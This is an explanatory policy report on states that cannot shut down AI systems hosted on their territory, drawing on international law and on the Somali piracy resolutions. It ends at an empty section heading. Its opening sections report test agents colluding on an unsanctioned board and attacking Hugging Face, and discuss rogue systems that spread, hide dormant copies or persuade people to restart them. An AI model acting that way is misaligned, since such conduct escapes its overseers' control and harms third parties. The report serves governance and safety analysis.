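# States unable to act against AI infrastructure on their territory

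## What a state needs in order to shut down a hosted AI system

Every AI system runs on physical machines in some state's territory. That state, the host state, is the one entitled to order the machines shut down, but some host states could not enforce such an order. The regulator may have no legal power over data centres and no staff who understand them. The site may be in a region the government does not control, or the state may have collapsed, leaving nobody to give the order.

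A host state is unable to act when it wants to shut down an AI system but lacks the knowledge, legal power, skill or physical reach to do so. A state that could act but chooses not to is unwilling, and if it tells other states that it cannot act, it is feigning inability. As of October 2026, no state is publicly known to have tried and failed to switch off an AI system on its territory. The available evidence comes from other things that governments could not deal with alone, including pirate ships, criminal servers, cryptocurrency mines and abandoned radioactive sources, which are only partly comparable to AI systems.

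The question became more pressing in July 2026. Between the 11th and the 13th, a large group of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI, which gave its own account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), had traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

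Other disclosures came at about the same time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. All of these events happened in tests that developers and evaluators had set up, and none involved a government trying and failing to shut a system down. Still, OpenAI needed a week to connect the agents with the attack even though it was running them, and a government that had only licensed the building would start from a much weaker position.

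### What hosting consists of

The building that hosts an AI system provides floor space, cooling and locked doors for the servers. Most sites of any size have batteries and diesel generators as well as grid power, so cutting the grid supply may not stop the servers until the fuel runs out or somebody switches off the generators. Each server used for AI usually carries several accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic a large model needs. The model itself is a set of files, called weights, on the servers' storage. Cutting all power to the servers stops the model from running but does not erase the files.

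Two different companies often stand behind one machine. The operator runs the building, employs the technicians and holds the power contract. The tenant rents space or computing time and decides what software runs. It may be a company in another country that has never sent anyone to the site, and it may sublet to customers of its own. An order to the operator therefore reaches someone who has the keys but may not know which machines matter, while an order to the tenant reaches someone who knows but may sit outside the jurisdiction. (A large cloud company running its own software in its own buildings is both at once. That leaves one addressee, possibly one with more lawyers than the regulator.)

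Cables owned by one or more telecommunications companies connect the site to the internet, sometimes with a satellite link as backup. Cutting all these connections prevents a system from acting on anything outside the building, but the system keeps running, and a tenant abroad can no longer stop it remotely.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds an emergency framework around five things an AI system needs to keep running, which he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He argues that a system operating worldwide needs all five, though some of them may be enough to keep it running locally. The first three are the ones that matter for a single host state, because a government can hope to find them on its own territory and turn them off.

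### The six steps of a shutdown

A government first has to learn of the problem. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the victim may notice before the operator does. When the victim is abroad, the host state depends on a foreign government or company to tell it. Domestic reporting rules may not help much. Schwab and colleagues found that duties to report AI incidents mostly use channels that lawmakers created for other purposes, and apply to whoever the older rules already covered, such as supervised firms and platforms.

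The state then has to find the machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives tracing an internet address as one way to do this. In the paper's optimistic scenario, a rogue system has spread to a few data centres that are easy to locate. In the pessimistic one, copies run on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible". The paper also grades the tools for keeping track of AI chips. Following shipments from manufacturers and inspecting data centres are graded "high", meaning that there are no technological obstacles, while chips that report their own location are graded "low". The grades measure only technology, and a host state may have neither inspectors nor rules obliging operators to let them in.

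The third requirement is a lawful order. A statute must empower an official to close a site or disconnect a customer quickly, using evidence that may come from a foreign intelligence service. Without such a statute, a cautious operator will refuse to comply because its tenants could sue it for breach of contract, and a court may suspend the order while the system keeps running.

Someone must then contact the operator or go to the site. A telephone call is often enough. If the operator does not answer or does not comply, the state needs police who can force entry, and the police must control the road to the site.

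Barnett and colleagues judge that cutting the power or the network is relatively straightforward technically, so long as the system is confined to data centres. The more likely difficulty is disruption to other tenants. A technician who knows the layout can isolate one tenant's racks, but an official without that knowledge has to shut down the whole building, which may also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments. For systems that have spread beyond data centres, the paper only suggests topics for further research, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and says it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible at all.

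Last, the system has to stay off. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident while it is under way, from what he calls threat neutralization, which removes the cause before anyone restores service. If the authorities skip the second step, the incident can start again once service is restored. A system that resists control might have left dormant copies on other devices, or might persuade somebody to restart it. Gruetzemacher is writing about loss of control, which he defines, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The same problem arises in more ordinary cases, such as when a criminal group keeps a backup of its agent with a second hosting company. If that company is abroad, even a capable host state cannot remove the backup on its own. Gruetzemacher sets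 geopolitics aside, but he observes that dealing with an entrenched system would take either coordination between states or violations of sovereignty.

### Where each kind of inability bites

The three conditions named at the start interrupt this sequence at different points. The entries in the table are reasoned expectations that nobody has had occasion to test.

| Step | Weak regulator | Site in territory outside the government's control | Collapsed state |
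|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | Often fails; no duty to report | Depends on warnings from abroad | Depends on warnings from abroad, with perhaps nobody to receive them |
| Find the machines | Often fails; no register of sites or tenants | Partly possible from a distance | Only outsiders could do it |
| Issue a lawful order | Fails if no statute fits | Works on paper | Works only if a recognised government survives |
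| Reach the site or operator | Works | Fails | Fails, or depends on whoever holds the area |
| Cut power or network | Works with the operator's help | Possible only where a line or cable crosses government-held land | Possible only from abroad |
| Keep the system off | Fails without monitoring | Fails | Fails |

A weak regulator is probably the most common of the three. Schwab and colleagues searched the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding. Almost none of the bodies responsible for evaluating models had the power to act on their findings. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to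 evaluate their models.

Those figures come from a working paper with a dataset frozen at 30 July 2026. They describe rules about AI models, not the general powers that a state may hold over buildings, electricity or criminal evidence. A fire inspector or an investigating judge might well be able to close a server hall that the AI regulator has no power to close. However, the sample consists of jurisdictions that are influential as markets or rule-makers, and the position is likely to be worse in states without that influence.

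In contested territory, a government can order a shutdown more easily than it can enforce one. Even if its own courts would uphold the order, an operator in an area outside the government's control can ignore it or follow the wishes of the de facto authority, meaning a body that governs territory without recognition as its lawful government. The government may still be able to cut off the site's power or network connection without entering the building, if the power line or cable runs through land it holds.

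A collapsed state fails at nearly every step, but it is also unlikely to host a large AI system, which needs steady power, cooling and maintenance. A few servers with a generator and a satellite link are more plausible, and could store a copy of the system or run a small model. A state could also collapse after somebody has built a data centre there.

### Whether another state may step in

A host state that cannot complete these steps may ask another state (the assisting state) to do part of the work by sending people, equipment or information. The assisting state needs the host state's permission, because no state may enforce its law on another's territory without that state's consent. The clearest example of how strictly this rule applies is a dispute between the United Kingdom and Albania before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states.

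On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died by the British count. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's expressed wishes, cut 22 mines loose and took two to Malta for examination. Britain relied in part on an international mine-clearance agreement and on permission from Greece, but the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) found this argument unconvincing. Britain's main defence was that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. It first claimed a right to intervene in another state for that purpose, which the court rejected, saying that such a right would in the nature of things belong to the most powerful states. Britain also justified securing the mines as self-help. The court accepted that Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions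 was an extenuating circumstance, but still held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

A government whose hospitals are under attack from a server hall in a country that does not or cannot stop the attack is in much the same position as Britain in 1946, when the Royal Navy swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. The host's failure to act does not by itself give another state the right to enter its territory. Some states claim a right to use force where the host is "unwilling or unable" to act, but that is a separate and disputed argument. The sanction against Britain was mild, since the court treated its declaration of the violation as sufficient satisfaction.

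The minesweepers were physically present, whereas a foreign agency might switch off a server remotely. States disagree about whether that would breach the host state's sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory breaches sovereignty. Most Western and like-minded states, including Japan, require physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a standalone rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

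Kurosaki is concerned with the theft and corruption of AI models, which may have no visible effect and so not meet the middle camp's test. A remote shutdown is different because it is meant to cause a loss of functionality. Switching off a server abroad without consent would therefore seem to be unlawful on the first two views, and it is mainly the British and American positions that leave room to argue otherwise. He also thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest view, but this is a forecast based partly on his reading of what states now want to protect.

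A state can consent to another state shutting down an AI system on its territory. Under Article 20 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the shutdown then does not wrong the consenting state, as long as the consent is valid and the shutdown stays within its limits. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers treat them as the standard statement of the law of state responsibility.

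- The consent must be valid, and the article does not say who can give it. Somalia's government authorised foreign navies to enter its waters while it controlled little of its own coast, so weakness alone has not stopped a recognised government from consenting in practice.
- It covers "a given act". Permission to disconnect one tenant would not extend to copying the disks of the tenant next door.
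- It works only in relation to the state that gives it. If a copy of the system runs in a second country, the assisting state needs that country's consent as well.

### What the host state owes to others

The same judgment is the main authority on the host state's own duty. The ICJ held that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the resulting standard due diligence. It requires a state to take the measures reasonably available to it against serious harm to others from its territory.

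The word "knowingly" meant that Britain had to prove Albania knew of the mines. The court refused to presume this merely because Albania controlled the waters. Because Albania also controlled the direct evidence, the court let Britain prove knowledge by inference, provided that the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts visited one of the Albanian lookout posts on a moonless night and saw and heard a boat sailing without lights. The court concluded that Albania must have known of the minelaying.

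The court then held Albania responsible only for failing to warn the British ships, which was plainly within its power. Albania had said it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and the court did not blame it for failing to clear the mines. The court also accepted that a general notice to shipping might have been impossible if the mines had been laid the night before. But Albania's lookouts reported the squadron at about one o'clock, and nobody signalled to the ships before the first mine exploded shortly before three.

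Judge Zoričić dissented, in part because he thought Albania's silence in 1946 was poor evidence of guilty knowledge when its government was new and had no experience of international practice. Anyone deciding whether a host state's inability is real will face the same problem, because an inexperienced government and a dishonest one can behave alike.

The analogy between mines and servers holds better for the duty to warn than for proof of knowledge. A coastguard can see a ship laying mines 500 metres away, but nobody can tell from outside a server hall what it is computing. A court would therefore have little ground for saying that a government must have known, unless another state had sent it a specific warning with an address.

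Governments have since said how they understand the duty in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page run by a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, quotes positions from 2019 to 2024. Those that accept a binding duty generally describe it as one of conduct, which a state can meet even if the harm continues. The African Union says it requires measures that are feasible given a state's capacity and means. Switzerland calls it a variable standard, and the Czech Republic would take account of a state's technological and financial resources. The Netherlands gives the example of an attack on it that uses servers in another country. It may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not any state is behind the attack.

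None of the statements CCDCOE quotes addresses an AI agent acting without human instructions. The Dutch wording would probably cover such an agent, because it includes harmful activity that merely uses networks on a state's territory. Wording that mentions only state and non-state actors is less certain to apply.

Several governments doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace. Israel says that it currently is not, New Zealand is not yet convinced, and the United Kingdom and the United States see too little state practice to support it. Jack Kenny, of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, argues that states at the United Nations have agreed only on a voluntary norm. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because the United States also believes that a state must take reasonable steps against harmful activity from its territory once it has been told of it. But the remedy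 depends on whether the duty is binding. Switzerland and Denmark hold that a breach may entitle the injured state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, and a state can only breach a duty that binds it.

States that accept the duty in their statements expect less of a host state that really is unable to act, but they still expect something. Canada treats the duty as an expectation and has not settled whether it is law. It would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to something it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew. Austria holds that every state must build some minimum capacity and, at the very least, inform the state suffering the harm. Estonia includes accepting assistance among the measures a state might take. A government that could not reach the site and turned down a workable offer of help without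 giving a reason would have trouble arguing that it had done what it could.

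## Somalia: foreign navies in territorial waters with the government's consent

Between 2008 and 2022, foreign warships pursued pirates inside Somalia's territorial waters with the permission of a government that could not police those waters itself. Somalia had gone years without an effective government after President Siad Barre fell in 1991. The Transitional Federal Government, formed in 2004, did not control the whole country, according to *Non-international armed conflict in Somalia*, an entry in RULAC, a Geneva database of armed conflicts. Somaliland, in the north-west, had declared independence in 1991, although no state recognised it at the time, and Puntland, in the north-east, had declared itself autonomous in 1998. The Transitional Federal Government controlled the rest in name only, according to Mondaq's *Somalia the Gulf of Aden and Piracy*.

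Armed groups had been seizing ships for ransom since the 1990s, claiming to protect Somali fishing grounds from foreign boats and the coast from waste dumping. *Piracy, Law of the Sea, and Use of Force* (Treves, 2009) says that piracy grew greatly after 2000, and especially after 2006. The average ransom eventually exceeded $5 million. The US Congressional Research Service's *Piracy off the Horn of Africa* cites estimates that piracy cost the world economy between $7 billion and $12 billion a year.

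Under the law of the sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. But territorial waters, which reach up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, fall under the authority of the coastal state. Somali pirates often captured a ship on the high seas and then took it into territorial waters to wait for the ransom. Foreign warships had no right to follow them there, and Somalia lacked the means to act against them.

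### Resolution 1816, clause by clause

The Security Council, the UN organ that can authorise force, closed this gap on 2 June 2008, when all fifteen members voted for resolution 1816. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia’s Coast* (2008) contains the resolution's full text.

In the preamble, the Council took into account that the transitional government lacked the capacity to intercept pirates, or to patrol and secure either its territorial waters or the sea lanes beyond them. Nobody had to prove this over the government's objections, since the Secretary-General had reported on 9 November 2007 that the government needed help and would welcome it.

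In a letter of 27 February 2008, Somalia's representative at the UN conveyed the government's consent to urgent assistance in securing the territorial and international waters off Somalia's coast. In paragraph 9, the Council affirmed that it had granted the authorisation only after receiving this letter.

The Council also acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding decisions, including decisions to use force, once it has found a threat to international peace. It found that the situation in Somalia was already such a threat and that piracy made it worse, but not that piracy was a threat in itself.

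Paragraph 7 allowed cooperating states to enter Somali territorial waters and use "all necessary means" to repress piracy and armed robbery at sea. The Council usually uses that phrase to authorise force, but here it limited the phrase to what the law already allowed against pirates on the high seas. Navies could therefore board, seize and arrest a few miles closer to shore, but gained no general permission to fight in Somalia. The text includes armed robbery because the legal definition of piracy covers only attacks on the high seas by one ship on another, and some Somali attacks took place entirely in territorial waters.

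Only states that were cooperating with the transitional government, and whose names it had given to the Secretary-General beforehand, could use the permission. The government had hardly any ships, but it could still decide whose ships came because it could leave a state off the list.

The authority lasted six months. The Council asked cooperating states to report on their actions within three months and the Secretary-General to report within five, so that it would have both reports before the authority expired. It said it would consider renewing the authority "upon the request of the TFG", the transitional government, and without a request it would lapse.

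Cooperating states also had to make sure that their operations did not in practice block innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross territorial waters peacefully. The Council called for technical help, at Somalia's request, to build up the country's own coastal security. Because Somalia was under an arms embargo, the Council had to exempt this help.

In the last restriction, the Council affirmed that the authorisation applied only to Somalia and "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law". Customary law develops from what states do when they believe the law requires or allows it, so years of naval patrols might otherwise have counted as evidence of a new right to enter a weak state's waters. Treves thinks the clause would be a strong argument against anyone claiming such a right, though it might be overcome if the Council routinely granted similar permissions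 elsewhere.

### Why Indonesia and others insisted on the limits

Before the vote, Indonesia's representative, Hasan Kleib, set out his country's conditions: the resolution must not modify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or become a basis for customary law, and it must deal solely with Somalia (verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *5902nd meeting*, 2008). States had negotiated the Convention for decades to balance the interests of coastal states against those of states whose ships pass by. Kleib also asked the Council to be cautious about piracy in other parts of the world. He was pleased that the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, would brief the Council only on cases that all affected coastal states had agreed to raise.

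Kleib did not mention Indonesia's own piracy problem, but it probably mattered. Indonesia is an archipelago on some of the world's busiest shipping routes. A rule that foreign navies may enter the waters of any state that fails to suppress piracy could have applied to Indonesia.

South Africa's representative said that the threat to peace was the situation in Somalia, not piracy in itself. The distinction mattered because if the Council had declared piracy a threat to peace, it could have used Chapter VII on any coast that had pirates. China wanted the resolution to rest on Somalia's consent and to cover only Somali territorial waters, and Viet Nam and Libya put narrow readings of the resolution on record after the vote. A leaked American diplomatic cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a lot of work behind the scenes to meet the concerns of Indonesia, Viet Nam and China. If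 the cable is accurate, the limits were among the concessions made to secure a unanimous vote.

### A longer mandate, then action on land

Six months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1846 (2008)* extended the arrangement for a year and opened it to regional organisations. This allowed the European Union to act as a body, and its naval force, Operation Atalanta, began work that December. Two weeks after Resolution 1846, the Council adopted Resolution 1851, which let the same states and organisations take "all necessary measures that are appropriate in Somalia" to suppress piracy, including measures on land.

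| Resolution | Somalia's letter | Adopted | Days between | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 27 February 2008 | 2 June 2008 | 96 | Territorial waters | Six months |
| 1846 | 20 November 2008 | 2 December 2008 | 12 | Territorial waters | Twelve months |
| 1851 | 9 December 2008 | 16 December 2008 | 7 | Somalia, including land | Until early December 2009 |

French troops had already pursued pirates on the Somali mainland on 11 April 2008, after the release of the crew of a French cruise ship, *Le Ponant*. They captured six of the pirates and recovered part of the ransom. Nine days later, Somalia's prime minister said that his government encouraged such steps. Treves reports that uncertainty about the meaning and scope of this statement led France to propose the text that became resolution 1851. Other accounts, including the American Society of International Law's *International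 Legal Responses to Piracy off the Coast of Somalia*, credit the United States with drafting and promoting the final version. In any case, praise after a raid is weaker than prior permission, because it means at most that the government will not complain.

The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes States to Use Land-Based Operations in Somalia* (2008) records the debate. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued that operations at sea were not enough and that pursuing pirates on land would have a significant impact. Her British counterpart, David Miliband, agreed that the resolution allowed force on land, as long as it was necessary and proportionate. Belgium wanted the power to be exceptional, limited in time and strictly controlled. South Africa feared that it could harm innocent Somalis. Costa Rica said that the Somali government must always have "the last word", and would have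 liked the operative paragraph to end by saying so. The United States had already withdrawn draft wording about Somali airspace because other members objected.

States hardly used the permission to act on land. The first publicly acknowledged use came in May 2012, almost three and a half years after the vote, when the EU's force attacked a pirate supply base on the shore near Haradheere. Military and maritime experts had said throughout the crisis that action ashore was the most likely way to disrupt piracy. Governments that had the legal authority and the host's consent still preferred to stay at sea, presumably because a mistake on land would have worse consequences.

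In Resolution 1851, the Council also endorsed an arrangement relevant to any kind of assisted enforcement. It invited navies to carry "shipriders", law-enforcement officers from a country willing to take custody of pirates, often one in the region. These officers could make arrests under their own country's law, so the case would not depend on the law of the navy that captured the pirates. In Somali territorial waters, shipriders needed the transitional government's advance consent, in addition to the warship's permission to be there.

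### What the Council added to Somalia's consent

Valid consent makes a foreign act on a state's territory lawful, so Somalia's letter could in principle have been enough. The Security Council can also authorise force under Chapter VII without asking the host state, and Treves concludes that Somalia's consent seems to have been legally unnecessary. The Council nevertheless insisted on both Somalia's consent and Chapter VII authorisation every time.

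Council members disagreed about whether Somalia's consent or Chapter VII mattered more as a legal ground. Indonesia held that the Somali government's request and consent were the legal basis for whatever the Council did, which would mean that the Council only organised help Somalia had already allowed. The sponsors' choice of Chapter VII suggests that the Council did more than this, because it would not have needed Chapter VII merely to endorse an invitation.

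There were practical reasons for having both the government's consent and the Council's authorization. Treves mentions that consent spared the Council an argument about how far Somalia's territorial waters extended. Somalia claimed 200 nautical miles where the Convention allows 12, and a captain who had the government's permission did not need to know which figure was right. The Council gave every navy the same written terms. Otherwise each navy would have had to negotiate its own agreement with a barely functioning government, and a defence lawyer could have questioned each agreement separately. The Council also published the limits of its authorization, which reassured the states that feared a precedent.

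The Council's most important addition was probably to settle who could speak for Somalia. A letter of consent from a weak government is only as good as that government's claim to represent the state, and in 2008 there were good reasons to doubt the transitional government's claim. It did not hold the coasts of Somaliland and Puntland. Ethiopian troops and an African Union force were fighting its war, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council in December that the division between its president and prime minister could affect the functioning of the government itself.

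Under the traditional doctrine, a government may invite foreign forces because it has effective control of the state. Somalia's transitional government did not, so its consent is open to challenge. Using recognition as the test instead may not solve the problem, because a state that wants to intervene will recognise whichever faction invites it. During the Cold War, some invitations came from groups created to issue them. A government that depends on foreign soldiers to survive is also in a weak position to refuse a foreign request.

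On the other side, if only governments in full control could consent, collapsed states, which need help most, could never accept it. The transitional government held Somalia's seat at the UN, and all fifteen Council members accepted its letter, including those most anxious about sovereignty. The consent was also easier to accept because pirates were not competing to govern Somalia, and the usual objection to inviting foreign troops into a divided country is that they decide who rules it. The federal government that replaced the transitional one in 2012 kept giving consent for nearly a decade before withdrawing it, which suggests that it regarded the consent as Somalia's own.

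The second view seems stronger for what the navies did. It would be weaker for a letter that no international body had endorsed, or for an operation that helped the government against a domestic rival. An operation against an AI data centre in a breakaway region could easily help the government in this way, since the authorities there may tax the centre, guard it or depend on it.

### Captured suspects and the shortage of courts

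Navies soon found it easier to capture pirates than to decide what to do with them. The law of the sea allows the capturing state to try the suspects but does not require it to. In the preamble to resolution 1851, the Council noted that a lack of capacity, domestic legislation and clarity about what to do with captured pirates had hindered the campaign and in some cases led to their release without trial, though the Council did not say how many were released.

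Treves attributes the reluctance mainly to concern for the suspects' human rights. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Community therefore agreed with Kenya to send suspects there for trial, on condition that Kenya respected those rights. Seychelles later tried suspects too, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime helped provide prison places in Somaliland and Puntland so that men convicted abroad could serve their sentences in Somalia.

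Shutting down an AI system might leave no suspects to try, but the same problem would arise with anything else an assisting state took away. Someone would have to keep the seized disks as evidence, decide which court may use them, and return what belongs to uninvolved customers. The navies off Somalia had permission to make seizures before anyone had settled such questions.

### Why the attacks declined

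The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a non-profit that collects piracy reports for the shipping industry, recorded more than 200 Somali attacks a year from 2009 to 2011, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). Attacks then fell sharply. Pirates still held four ships and 57 hostages in August 2013. As of 2021, they had taken no ship for ransom since March 2017, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2608 (2021), Security Council Renews Authorization* (2021).

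Three explanations compete, and each has some support.

Naval patrols are the obvious explanation for the fall in attacks. Baird Maritime's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* reports that the IMB, in its review of that year, credited a sustained naval presence with a strong deterrent effect. In two attacks far from shore that November, well-prepared crews and a fast naval response kept everyone safe. However, warships had permission to enter territorial waters from June 2008 and Atalanta began patrolling that December, yet attacks stayed above 200 a year for three more years. The patrols may have needed time to become effective, or something else alongside them.

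Changes on the ships fit the dates better. Around the same years, shipping companies fitted barbed wire, water cannon and strongrooms, followed industry guidance on routes and lookouts, and hired armed guards. Danish Shipping, a shipowners' association, says ships that follow the guidance are generally far less vulnerable. That is plausible, but careful companies probably also run faster and better-maintained ships, so a simple comparison will exaggerate the measures' effect. The effect of guards is also hard to separate from that of wire and strongrooms, because many ships had all three.

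The third explanation for the decline in piracy is political change on land. China and South Africa told the Council in 2008 that piracy was a symptom of Somalia's collapse. In his November 2021 report, the Secretary-General credited the federal government alongside the shipping industry and the foreign navies, but warned that pirate groups were still present and that the root causes needed more work. Somalia was poor and divided both when piracy boomed and when it stopped, so conditions on land cannot explain the whole decline.

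These changes came within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The effect of resolution 1816 is even harder to isolate, because the navies would have patrolled the high seas without it. Permission to enter territorial waters probably mattered most for ships that pirates had already captured and anchored near the coast.

### How the authority ended

The Council renewed the arrangement unanimously every year for more than a decade, each time with Somalia's written consent. In *Suppressing Somali Piracy*, Roach (2010) asked whether the government had to authorise each navy again at every renewal.

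In late 2021 Somalia asked the Security Council to stop renewing the authorisation for foreign navies to operate in its waters. It argued that piracy had declined, that the federal government should take over more of its own security, and that the remaining task was to address the social and economic causes of piracy. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiations in *Somalia* (2021). The United States, which was drafting the text, proposed the usual twelve months. Somalia moved from no renewal to two months, the United States suggested six, and the Council settled on three in resolution 2608 of 3 December. Estonia, France and Ireland complained afterwards, with France warning of a security vacuum and Ireland saying the short term might end Operation Atalanta.

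The pressure continued in February 2022, when the EU's ambassador asked for at least nine more months, as Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2022) records. The United Kingdom acknowledged that Somalia would prefer a bilateral framework for maritime cooperation but wanted to keep the measures until one existed. Somalia did not change its mind, and its *Letter dated 26 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative of Somalia* (2022) stated that it no longer requested a renewal because the resolution had achieved its objective and there had been no attacks for four years.

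The authority expired on 3 March 2022. Some accounts say 31 March, but the three months ran from 3 December. The Kenya Times reported that the Council let the date pass without any announcement. Dryad Global's *UN authorisation to fight piracy in Somali waters lapses* explains that navies could still fight pirates on the high seas, but not in Somali territorial waters.

This episode is the best evidence on the relation between consent and Chapter VII. Several Council members thought the measures should continue, and the Council could legally have continued them without Somalia's consent. But it had spent thirteen years affirming that consent was a precondition, and it did not try. *Is Somali piracy finally under control?*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, explains that Somalia had come to see the renewals as an unfair imposition, partly because it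 had made progress in securing its own coast. A government may also overstate its ability, because admitting that it still needs foreign help is embarrassing and sometimes loses votes.

### The return of attacks

The IMB had warned that letting the authority lapse might encourage piracy. Attacks did not return until late 2023, more than a year and a half after the lapse. The IMB counted eight incidents in 2024 and five in 2025. Between January and September 2026, Somali pirates attacked 15 ships and hijacked eight of them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). They took 85 seafarers hostage on four tankers, two cargo ships and two dhows, according to ABC Color's *La piratería somalí se quintuplica en 2026* (2026). That was 94 per cent of all the hostages taken at sea worldwide.

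Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of incident. NDTV's *Rise In Somali Pirate Attacks And A Shift Towards Red Sea Route* (2026) used naval data to count 29 incidents by 24 August, including at least 12 hijackings. The Times of Israel's *In reported first, Somali pirates hijack UAE ship from Yemen* (2026) reported at least 16 attacks from April to late November, the most since 2013. All these numbers are much lower than those of 2009 to 2011, and the IMB considers the pirates' reach much shorter than it was then.

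The totals understate the violence. On 21 April, men with rifles and grenade launchers seized the tanker *Honour 25*. PortNews' *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents* (2026) reports that five of its crew were dead by the time Puntland's forces recovered the ship in late September and captured 16 suspects. The five appear to be the first crew members killed by Somali pirates in more than ten years.

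The lapse of the Council's authority does not explain the surge well, because the surge came long after it. War involving Iran disrupted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and NDTV notes that carriers have increasingly had to sail around southern Africa, which brings more ships within the pirates' reach. Danish Shipping also cites drought, illegal fishing, economic hardship and weak government in Somalia. The lapse may still have made hijackings harder to end. Pirates took most of the captured ships towards the Somali coast, and a foreign navy that follows them there now needs Somalia's permission each time.

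Somalia sometimes consents to foreign forces operating in its waters. In late August 2026, Somali and Turkish forces freed a hijacked ship at Mogadishu, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Somalische Piraten kapern Frachter vor jemenitischer Küste* (2026). This joint operation was close to the bilateral cooperation Somalia wanted in 2022, and it required no Security Council resolution. The Council seems to be moving in the same direction. On 30 November 2026, it renewed separate sanctions against the armed group al-Shabaab but removed the power to inspect ships in Somali territorial waters, while keeping that power on the high seas, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026).

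### From ships to a building on land

A government that could not shut down a data centre could copy much of Somalia's paperwork. It could write a letter saying that it lacked the means, naming the states it wanted help from, describing what they were permitted to do, setting an end date and requiring a report. It could give this consent even if it did not control the area, as Somalia did for the coast of Puntland. The Security Council deliberately kept resolution 1816 from making the Somali case a legal precedent, but the drafting is still useful.

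The first obstacle is speed. Resolution 1816 came 96 days after Somalia's letter, a delay that was tolerable for piracy but would not be for an AI agent attacking hospitals. Resolution 1851 came only seven days after a later letter, no doubt because the Council already had agreed wording and a working relationship with the government. Even seven days is slow for a computer emergency, so the government would have to consent in advance to a defined act.

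The drafters in 2008 could also borrow their rules of conduct. They told navies to do in territorial waters what the law already allowed on the high seas, and naval lawyers knew those rules. No such body of law covers switching off another party's AI system. A consent letter would have to specify whether the assisting state may cut power to the whole building or only to one tenant, whether it may copy the weights, and who pays if it disconnects the wrong customer. The clause on innocent passage is a reasonable model for protecting other tenants, though separating customers who share the same machines is harder than letting a freighter pass.

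The comparison is weakest on access. Warships could reach Somali waters from the open sea, so the transitional government's lack of control on land did not hinder them. A team sent to a data centre has to travel by road or helicopter, and whoever holds the area can stop it. The relevant part of the Somali record is therefore the permission to act on land, which had little known use. In 2026 Puntland's own forces recovered the *Honour 25*. If a data centre were in a region like Puntland, the assisting state would need the recognised government's consent to act lawfully and the regional authorities' cooperation to enter the site.

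None of the Security Council's five permanent members had an interest in protecting pirates. China told the Council that pirates had attacked six of its ships, and Russia had sent its navy. A dangerous AI system, however, might belong to a company from one of those five countries, whose government might dispute that the system was dangerous or object to foreign engineers handling the company's model. If that government vetoed a resolution, the host state could rely only on its own consent, without the Council's confirmation that it was entitled to consent.

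A data centre is in one respect an easier target than piracy. Navies had to patrol for years because pirates could buy new boats, whereas a team with the right access could shut down a data centre in an afternoon. The host state's consent would have to last only that long, unless someone had to stay to prevent a restart.

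## Libya and Syria: who decides that a state is unable to act

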